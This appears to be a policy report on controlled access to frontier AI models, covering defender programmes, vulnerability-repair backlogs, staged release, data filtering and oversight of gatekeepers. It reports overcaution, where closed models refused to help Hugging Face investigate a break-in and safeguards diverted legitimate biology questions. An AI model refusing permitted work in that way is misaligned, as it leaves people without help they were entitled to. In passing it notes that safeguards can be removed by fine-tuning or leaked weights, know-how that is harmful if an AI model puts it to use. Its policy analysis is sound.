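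The model found flaws that people and older tools had missed for decades. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported similar results from partners. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model. Partners found at least 10,000 serious flaws altogether, but the update did not give the total number repaired.

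Anthropic reported that the organisations that joined in June came from over 15 countries and that many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among the new members, but according to other reports ENISA was still negotiating terms.

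### The repair bottleneck

Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws, programmers fix 100 a month, and attackers get an equally good model after five months. The number still open on that day is

1,000 − (100 × 5) = 500

Finding more flaws does not help if the rate of repair stays the same. If the model had found 2,000, programmers would still have fixed 500 and left 1,500. The number fixed depends only on the rate of repair and the length of the head start. Doubling the rate therefore fixes as many flaws as extending the head start from five months to ten, and it doesn't require keeping anyone away from the model. The order of repairs also matters, because if 200 of the 1,000 flaws are severe and programmers start with those, they will have fixed every severe flaw within two months.

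Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software and reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. It publishes figures on this work. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
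| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed 532 flaws between the two dates, or about 99 a month, almost exactly the rate in the invented example. But Anthropic was reporting roughly 650 a month, and the backlog tripled. At 99 a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if nobody reported another flaw. When Moonshot published a model in November that matched Anthropic's at attacking networks, 88% of the reported flaws had no known fix, compared with the half that were still open when attackers caught up in the example.

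That percentage probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it was. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some are false alarms. Some real flaws are minor or out of an attacker's reach, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic says in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it had removed duplicate reports from the November totals.

The true backlog is probably larger. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had found, and judged 94% of the ones they checked to be real. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because nobody has had time to report them. Even after a flaw is fixed, users remain exposed until they install the fix.

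Maintainers repaired the most dangerous flaws faster than the rest, though still slowly. By 22 May they had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them, compared with 6% of all reported flaws. Anthropic expected more repairs soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. But several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, partly because they were receiving many worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

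Companies repairing their own code have done much better than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could pay to use. Anthropic says the companies were faster because they were fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of private reporting. The two sets of flaws may also have differed in difficulty. Still, the contrast suggests that by May paid programmers were scarcer than access to the best model, and that Anthropic's $4 million in donations may have been too small relative to its $100 million in free use.

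AI can write repairs too, and many Glasswing partners use it for that. People still have to test these repairs, since a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024.

### OpenAI's case for letting more defenders in

OpenAI preferred to give access to a larger group, with several levels of trust. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026), it described its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and argued that advanced tools should reach defenders broadly, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It soon built the programme into a wider service called Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described as more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully gated.

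Daybreak now has two main levels. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive work, such as reviewing code or analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. By September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, compared with roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing after its June expansion.

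The case for giving more defenders access is that attackers will soon have similar tools whatever any one developer does, and they attack hundreds of thousands of organisations. Every month a competent defender waits for approval uses up part of the head start. The case for giving fewer defenders access is that a few makers of widely used software can protect most people, with far fewer chances for the model to reach a criminal. Anthropic's figures on repairs partly support OpenAI's wider access. Companies that fixed their own code made quick progress with a publicly available model, so giving more of them access should speed up repairs. But more users searching the same volunteer-run software would mostly add to the flaws waiting to be fixed.

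By October, Anthropic had moved much closer to OpenAI's approach. The *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers the company's most capable models in three tiers, and Glasswing members moved into the highest tier.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
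| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

An individual can apply for the lowest tier with a government identity document and sometimes a photograph taken on the spot. A company that wants to run test attacks has to prove its experience, check its employees' backgrounds and follow stricter security rules. No tier permits mass destruction of data, extortion or physical damage.

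### The White House clearinghouse

If hundreds of organisations run similar models on the same software, they will find many of the same flaws and overwhelm maintainers with duplicate reports. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to prevent this. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry, checks them, and tells defenders which to deal with first. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War built it with companies and open-source groups, and the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun receiving reports.

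Gold Eagle does not order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it mainly as a way to coordinate, and notes that at the launch officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how they would protect the information. In September, the law firm Wiley's alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed the Treasury first among several managing agencies. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said that the government's promises were overblown but that the project could help organisations decide what to repair first.

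That help could be valuable. In the invented example, fixing the severe flaws first closed all of them in two months with no extra programmers. But a clearinghouse can't supply programmers to make the repairs, and its list of unrepaired flaws in a country's most important software would be dangerous. The list would be very valuable to a thief. It would also tempt a government that breaks into other people's systems, and the Department of War is one of the partners. People who worry about concentrated power should want to know who can read the list and whether anyone may delay a repair to keep using a flaw.

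### Who is left out

Ee and Kraprayoon supported Glasswing but observed that its first members were mostly large American firms. Those firms have customers worldwide, so a repair to Windows helps a clinic in Kenya as much as one in Seattle. But no launch partner has a reason to examine software that only one country or industry uses, such as a local tax system. Anthropic's June expansion helped, though 15 countries is still a small part of the world.

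Many hospitals, ports and small water companies run old equipment with few security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon think they have survived partly because skilled attackers were too few to bother with them. AI could quickly end that protection. Offering these organisations a model would achieve little on its own, because someone has to fit it to their systems and supervise it without interrupting patient care or the water supply. Security companies have little reason to build products for such small and varied customers.

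Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want a government-backed effort modelled on the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. Officials would decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools. One existing project has more than $40 million to find and repair flaws in hospital equipment. It includes a digital copy of a hospital's systems on which engineers can test repairs safely. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* also argues that government is best placed to solve such problems, partly because developers can't see the classified intelligence that shows whom attackers are targeting.

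OpenAI has made the largest private commitment. In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised use of Daybreak, training and technical help, starting with American water and power companies, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. It is also testing a training scheme with an organisation that already supports thousands of public bodies. If the help arrives, it answers much of the objection. But OpenAI wants recipients to use the money within six months, and replacing a water company's old control systems takes years. Much of the subsidy also pays for OpenAI's own products, and a utility that comes to rely on them may later have to pay full price.

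Volunteer maintainers mostly need time or money. Anthropic is working with a foundation that helps them sort reports of flaws. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* mentions a fund that open-source projects can apply to for help with repairs. Because the backlog exceeds 4,000 flaws, the next million dollars looks better spent on fixing them than on finding more.

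### When vetting fails or a rival catches up

Vetting will sometimes fail, and more often as programmes grow. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance each year of misusing the model or letting a thief use its account. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% a year, and with 2,000 it is about 86%. Anyone running a broad programme therefore has to assume that some accounts will be misused and be ready to catch it.

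Developers can give defenders early access because the model stays on servers the developers control or supervise. Anthropic makes approved organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, and by default it keeps, for 30 days, records of how people use its Mythos models. Some customers already had an exemption from record-keeping and can keep it, which protects their secrets but leaves less evidence for anyone investigating abuse. Vetting can also wrongly turn away honest people, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in.

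One company's restrictions achieve little if another company releases a similar model. This nearly happened the month Mythos Preview came out, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI later scored only three points lower at hacking. Defenders kept their head start that month because OpenAI also used safeguards and reserved the least restricted version for vetted users. But Anthropic was no longer the only company that could offer defenders such a model.

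Defenders' head start lasts only until the least cautious developer able to build a comparable model releases one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight rivals arrived sooner, in August and November. Anyone whose plan depends on every developer holding back should assume that defenders will have little time to adapt, and defenders should make the most urgent repairs first.

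### The developer's influence over its partners

Differential access gives a developer new power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, but in May it let them share findings and tools with regulators, maintainers and the public, according to Quartz (2026). The original rule may have been a sensible way to keep attackers from learning about flaws, but it let one company decide what hundreds of experts could tell everyone else. Anthropic relaxed the rule within weeks, which suggests that partners and outsiders had some influence too.

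The current rules still give Anthropic a lot of control. A security company that wants to use these models to serve its customers needs separate approval for each service, and it can't yet get approval for a product that lets customers instruct the model directly. Meanwhile, Anthropic sells its own product, Claude Security, which by November ran on its newest Mythos model. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* observed that the company was in effect selling protection against the threat it was warning about. There is a good safety reason to limit products that customers can instruct directly, because strangers could use them to attack. But Anthropic licenses its models to its competitors, so it should not be the only judge of when that risk justifies a limit.

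Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A foreign bank that wants the highest tier must satisfy the US government as well. After the June export order cut off every customer within hours, no foreign defender could safely treat this access as permanent. A defender refused by either Anthropic or OpenAI can apply to the other, but this helps less when the US government objects, because both companies are American.

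### Biology

Ee and Kraprayoon expect managed access to become relevant in biology too. Parts of the method should work there. A developer can vet a virologist just as it vets a security researcher. Scientists with early access to a powerful model could use it to develop vaccines, tests and better ways of screening DNA orders.

The head start itself is worth much less against disease than in software, because there may be no patch to apply. Software repairs arrive one at a time, and each is useful as soon as people install it, so defenders in the invented example fixed 500 flaws in five months. If a vaccine takes two years to make, a five-month lead ends before anyone is vaccinated. Scientists would gain most from early access if they used it to develop defences that work against many diseases.

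A failure of vetting could also do more damage in biology than in cybersecurity. If someone misuses a hacking model, the developer can close the account and the victim can often restore its systems. Once someone has learned how to make a dangerous virus, closing the account cannot undo that. But far fewer people need a model's full abilities in virology than need help with software security, so a strict limit would shut out fewer people who would put the model to good use.

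Anthropic has begun to give vetted biomedical researchers this kind of access. According to VKTR, the company's plan in June was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for some of them while keeping those against cyberattacks. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the resulting Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only in September. By November researchers could apply, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both life scientists and cyber defenders among those who can use the newest model.

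The programme mainly solves a problem that the safeguards create. The public version of the model passes some biology questions to a weaker model, which can spoil a legitimate experiment. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record each time this happens, because it affects whether others can reproduce their results. Vetted access lets scientists do ordinary research on drugs and diseases with fewer of these interruptions. This benefits research, but it is different from giving defenders time to prepare for an attack. Nobody appears to have published a measure of biological preparedness comparable to Anthropic's count of repaired flaws.

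## Which arrangements between closed and open could limit both dangers?

When vetted defenders and scientists get early access, the developer still decides who qualifies, and everyone else has to wait. Other proposals would widen access without giving attackers a dangerous model, or would limit how the people who control access can use that power. Most of these other proposals deal with misuse better than with concentration of power.

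### Staged release since GPT-2

The first well-known staged release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, says the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, then one with 774 million, and the full model with 1.5 billion about nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, it studied possible harms with outside partners. It found minimal evidence of misuse, which was one of its reasons for publishing the rest.

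OpenAI's trial showed that a developer can complete a staged release. It taught less about safety because OpenAI released smaller versions of the model first, so each stage showed how people used a weaker model than the next one to be published. In 2026, developers mostly kept the model the same and widened the group of users, which produces evidence about the model that will be released.

A staged release also fails if somebody leaks the weights. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, and Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman thinks substantial research into a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

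During a staged release, the developer chooses who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. In the disputes of 2026, developers and US officials made the choice instead.

### Structured access and its gatekeeper

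A staged release usually ends with everyone able to download the weights, but structured access can continue indefinitely. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed treating AI software as a tool that people use at arm's length, as well as information that they can share. The developer has to restrict what users do with the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the model runs in the cloud than on the user's own machine.

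Structured access protects against misuse better than anything except keeping the model secret, though jailbreaks and distillation leave gaps. It does not by itself limit concentration of power. The controls that let a developer cut off a terrorist also let it cut off a competitor, a critic or a whole country. A government can use them too, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. Shevlane saw much room to develop both the technology and the institutions around it, and four years later the technology has improved much more than the institutions.

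### The benefits of openness without the weights

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) looked for other ways to achieve what people want from open models. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, they advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models and instead proposed staged release and gated access, which would keep many of the benefits of open release.

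How well this works depends on the benefit. The table pairs each benefit drawn from Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models with its closest substitute.

| What people want from open weights | Closest substitute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Vetted auditors examine the weights | The developer may choose friendly auditors |
| Research on how models work | Approved researchers experiment in a sandbox, without holding the weights | Most researchers stay outside |
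| Adapting a model to a language or trade | A fine-tuning service | The developer can refuse a use |
| Privacy and offline use | A hosted service with strict privacy terms | Customers must trust the host and stay online |
| Freedom from a few suppliers | Several competing services | One government may control them all |

The substitutes are fairly good for auditors and researchers but poor for a hospital that wants to keep its data at home or a country that wants to be sure of keeping its AI. Local control of data and assured access are the benefits that matter most to people who fear concentrated power. Fine-tuning services also carry some danger, since researchers have used one to remove a closed model's protections. But *MAIAM* points out that the provider can detect such an attack and cut off access.

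### Tests before release

Other proposals make access depend on what a model can do. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. He argued that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

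A fair test of an open model has to be harsher than a test of a closed one. A closed developer can test its model with the filters and monitoring that customers will face, while an open developer has to assume, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss, that somebody will remove the refusals and train the model to do harm. The harsher standard is justified, but it gives closed developers a commercial advantage, so whoever runs the tests should be independent of both kinds of developer.

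Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposed tiers in which a developer may open a model only as far as it has demonstrated safety:

- Most models could still have open weights.
- If a frontier model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as approved scientists get medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a sandbox.
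- If nobody can release a model safely, it stays closed.

They object that every developer currently sets its own standard. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that general benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, but nobody outside the two companies could check either one's judgement. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add that OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models without comparable evaluations.

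One proposal is for government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds with experts on the relevant dangers. The body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty already has a scientific board that assesses new technology in this way.

The middle tier is the weakest protection against misuse. If 100 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. One leak would make the model available to any attacker, as happened when the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023.

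The top tier is the bigger problem for people who fear concentrated power. Özcan and colleagues accept that, as capabilities advance, there may eventually be models for which no form of openness is safe. Most of the world would then go without those models, while their developers would still have them. *MAIAM* deals with this better in one respect, because it adds a limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system. Under its rules, an independent body would also consider how independently a model acts, so a less capable model that can run for long periods without supervision could face the strictest controls.

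### The framework for open-weight developers

Tse and colleagues published the most detailed plan for open-weight developers in November 2026. It has six stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | What changes with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify risks | Lists possible misuse and accidents | The developer can't see later misuse, and a flaw spreads to everything others build on the model |
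| 2. Set thresholds | Defines unacceptable outcomes and early warnings | Warnings must come at a lower level of capability |
| 3. Analyse | Tests the model and compares it with what already exists | Tests must cover the most dangerous version an attacker could make |
| 4. Evaluate | Puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone | Controls on users no longer count once the weights are out |
| 5. Mitigate | Reduces the risk | Most of the work comes before release, or falls to hosting sites afterwards |
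| 6. Govern | Assigns responsibility and publishes documentation | Hosts and companies that adapt the model need their own procedures |

A developer publishes a model in the green zone, restricts or stages the release of one in the yellow zone, and suspends the release of one in the red zone. To set the thresholds, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might abuse it and what it could do after modification, then compares that exposure with society's ability to withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could therefore be acceptable the next if defences improve.

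The framework calls for a holistic judgement on this comparison rather than a formula, so two careful companies could put the same model in different zones. The developer makes that judgement, and usually wants to publish the model. Tse and colleagues want outside audits for open models that exceed the closed frontier, but no law requires a developer to follow the framework. They also leave unresolved who is responsible when somebody modifies a model to cause harm.

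The framework covers misuse and accidents, and treats the spread of power as a benefit of openness. It could therefore help limit the concentration of power by showing developers how to publish strong models responsibly. But a company that keeps its best model to itself can ignore the framework.

### Planned delay

If better defences can make a model safe to publish, a developer can hold back the weights until those defences are ready. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes this approach. The company, led by Mira Murati, published two open-weight models in July 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It would open a more dangerous model in steps:

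1. Defenders use the model through the company's service to find and repair weaknesses.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build better protection.
3. Vetted safety researchers study the weights directly.
4. The public uses it under monitoring, which shows how people try to misuse it.
5. The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports doing so.

Thinking Machines does not promise to reach the last step. It has not yet said what evidence would justify each step, or how to measure whether defences are ready. It also sells a fine-tuning service, so it would earn money during any delay between steps.

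Inkling did not test the plan, because Thinking Machines had no need to wait for better defences. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had tested the model. Four outside organisations tested Inkling, and the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. After these tests, it concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models.

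Tse and colleagues describe a staged release of GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access followed and the weights came last. But the delay was only two weeks. In that time, at the 2026 rate of about 99 repairs a month, volunteers would have fixed about 46 of the thousands of open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

If a developer promises to publish a model's weights on a fixed date, it can't keep them to itself forever, but defenders may not be ready by then. Promising to publish "when defences are ready" reduces the risk of misuse, but a developer that judges readiness itself can postpone publication indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would be to set a date and let an independent body extend it, with published reasons, only while particular defences are missing and no rival has published an equally capable model.

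### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Before publishing a model, a developer can also limit the dangerous knowledge it contains. If the model never learned how to make a virus, an attacker who removes its refusals gains much less.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. Some were trained on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to biological threats removed. According to EleutherAI's plain-language account of the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, software flagged any document containing at least two of about 6,000 terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, roughly 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small AI classifier to decide which flagged documents to remove in the last part of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

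The filtered models scored close to chance on one version of a test of weapons-related biology, with little or no loss in other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (pieces of text) from relevant scientific papers. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. By comparison, safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of further training.

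That is a large improvement, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable data could undo this safeguard with less than $100 of computing. Collecting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

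Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less.

Researchers can raise that cost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered one. But 20 times $100 is only $2,000, which wouldn't stop a determined group that had the data.

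A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A second safeguard helped, but none of the defences they tested held when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the information. They point out that an attacker who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, though this is less reassuring if the model can explain the paper to a novice.

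Filtering training data is more promising for biology than for hacking. Some biological knowledge comes from particular experiments, and a model would struggle to work it out for itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking through practice in controlled environments, which removing documents would not have prevented.

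Filtering's great advantage for people who fear concentrated power is that no one has to control access to the model after release. Everyone can have the same model as the developer, unless the developer trains a more complete one for itself.

### Removable knowledge

Vetted scientists may need the knowledge that a filter removes, but training a second frontier model for them would be extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed a cheaper method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic. They add a small module to each layer of the model for each risky subject. Virology text always updates the virology modules during training, but only some of it updates the general part of the model. The developer can then delete the virology modules, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

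They tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module was about as effective as filtering at removing knowledge. Because each of the four modules could be on or off, one training run produced a model with 16 combinations of knowledge. Separately training just the five versions they compared would have taken five times as much computation. The results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the removal became more effective as the models grew.

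The method also works better than filtering when the labels are imperfect. When the researchers labelled only half the training text, the model without the risky modules was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Some of the remaining ability is probably general skill with language, but it is still a lot to leave in a model that is supposed to be safe.

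Roland and colleagues tested an attacker with only about half a million tokens on each subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They also measured how well the model predicted text rather than whether it could help with a real task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so. Some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge to remove cleanly.

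A developer could delete the risky modules, publish the rest of the model and give vetted users the full version through its own service. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar division for closed models, with a filtered version for the public. Such a division would suit virology, because few people need that knowledge. It would suit hacking less well, because the developer would keep a powerful weapon while the public lost a tool for defending itself. Removable modules therefore need more outside supervision than filtering does.

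### Checks on whoever controls access

Even if some capabilities are too dangerous to publish in any form, people can still limit the power of those who hold them. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, object that private laboratories now decide who may test their models, what the tests cover and how much the public learns. They want new nonprofit institutions that work at the frontier, train researchers and advise policymakers. Governments, companies and philanthropists would guarantee these institutions permanent funding.

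They draw a comparison with medicine, where companies develop drugs but regulators and outside scientists help decide whether the drugs are safe and effective. They recall that the leading laboratories had similar public aims until the need for money changed them. The new institutions could face the same pressure if AI companies provided much of their funding.

Audits would be more useful if the developer could not choose the auditors or withdraw their access. Tse and colleagues argue that a proper audit of an open-weight model needs full access to the weights and internal states, and an audit of a dangerous closed model probably does too. The auditors could look for both weak safeguards and abuse by the developer. Any auditor with access could leak the model, but a few supervised auditors add much less risk than publishing the weights.

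Rules for access should be public, and anyone a gatekeeper refuses should be told why and be able to get a prompt decision from an independent appeals body. The encryption rules of the 1990s had no deadline or court review, and the White House framework of August 2026 is not public. Defenders would still need approval before an emergency, because appeals take time.

Legislatures and courts need access to capable models to supervise a government or company that has such models. If they rely on an account that the company can close, or that the executive can order it to close, they may lose access when they most need it. They should have copies on secure machines that they control, or contracts that neither the company nor the executive can cancel. This would add few users and little risk of misuse, and it would address the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

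A law could also forbid training a model to secretly serve one person or faction. Such loyalty is hard to detect in a finished model, so inspectors would need records of the training data, the developers' instructions to the model, and who approved each change. A small group that controlled the records could still falsify them, but requiring several independent people to approve changes would make that harder.

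Public computing power would let researchers check companies' claims without asking those companies for resources. O'Brien and colleagues used Isambard, a computing cluster that British universities help to maintain, for their attacks on filtered models. The cluster was enough for useful safety research on small models, but training a frontier model would take far more computing power. Whoever runs a public cluster decides who may use it, so it needs published rules and a way to appeal decisions too.

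These checks would protect people best if different bodies were responsible for them. A single ministry that approved models, appointed the auditors and ran the public computers would have more control over access to AI than any company it supervised.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Effect on misuse | Effect on concentration of power | Who holds the power | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
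| Staged release | Gives time to find problems, unless the weights leak | Limits the developer's control if it finishes the release | The developer, until the last stage | Yes: GPT-2 in 2019 and Stable Diffusion in 2022 |
| Structured access | Strong protection, with gaps from jailbreaks and distillation | None by itself | The developer and its government | Yes, widely |
| Substitutes for open weights | Safer than publication | Help researchers and auditors more than dependent customers | Mostly the developer | In part |
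| Mandatory tests of open and closed models | Could stop a dangerous release if the tests detect the danger | Depends on the tester's independence | The tester | Only voluntary versions |
| Tiered release | Strong at the top, weaker where vetted users receive weights | Keeps most models open but may close the best ones permanently | Those who set the standards | Only in part; LLaMA's vetted release leaked |
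| Open-weight risk framework | Useful if developers judge their own models honestly | Supports publication but not access to secret models | The open-weight developer | New; GLM-5.3 went through a similar release |
| Planned delay | Helps if defenders use the time | A fixed date limits the developer's control | The developer, or a body that can extend the date | Briefly, with GLM-5.3 |
| Data filtering | Raises the cost of misuse, mainly in biology | Everyone can have the same model | Nobody after release | Yes, in research and some released models |
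| Removable modules | Promising, but tested only against weak attackers | Lets the developer keep a fuller model than the public has | The developer | Only in research, up to 5 billion parameters |
| Independent audits | Can find weak safeguards | Expose abuse if auditors have full access | Auditors and whoever appoints them | In part, mostly on developers' terms |
| Published rules and appeals | Little direct effect | Limit arbitrary refusals | The appeals body | Some published rules, but few independent appeals |
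| Access for legislatures and courts | Adds a small risk | Counters exclusive access | Legislatures and courts | Mainly a proposal |
| Ban on hidden loyalties | Prevents one kind of misuse by insiders | Protects against secret control, but is hard to enforce | Inspectors and courts | Mainly a proposal |
| Public computing power | Supports safety research but needs supervision | Reduces researchers' dependence on companies | The public body that allocates it | Yes, below frontier scale |
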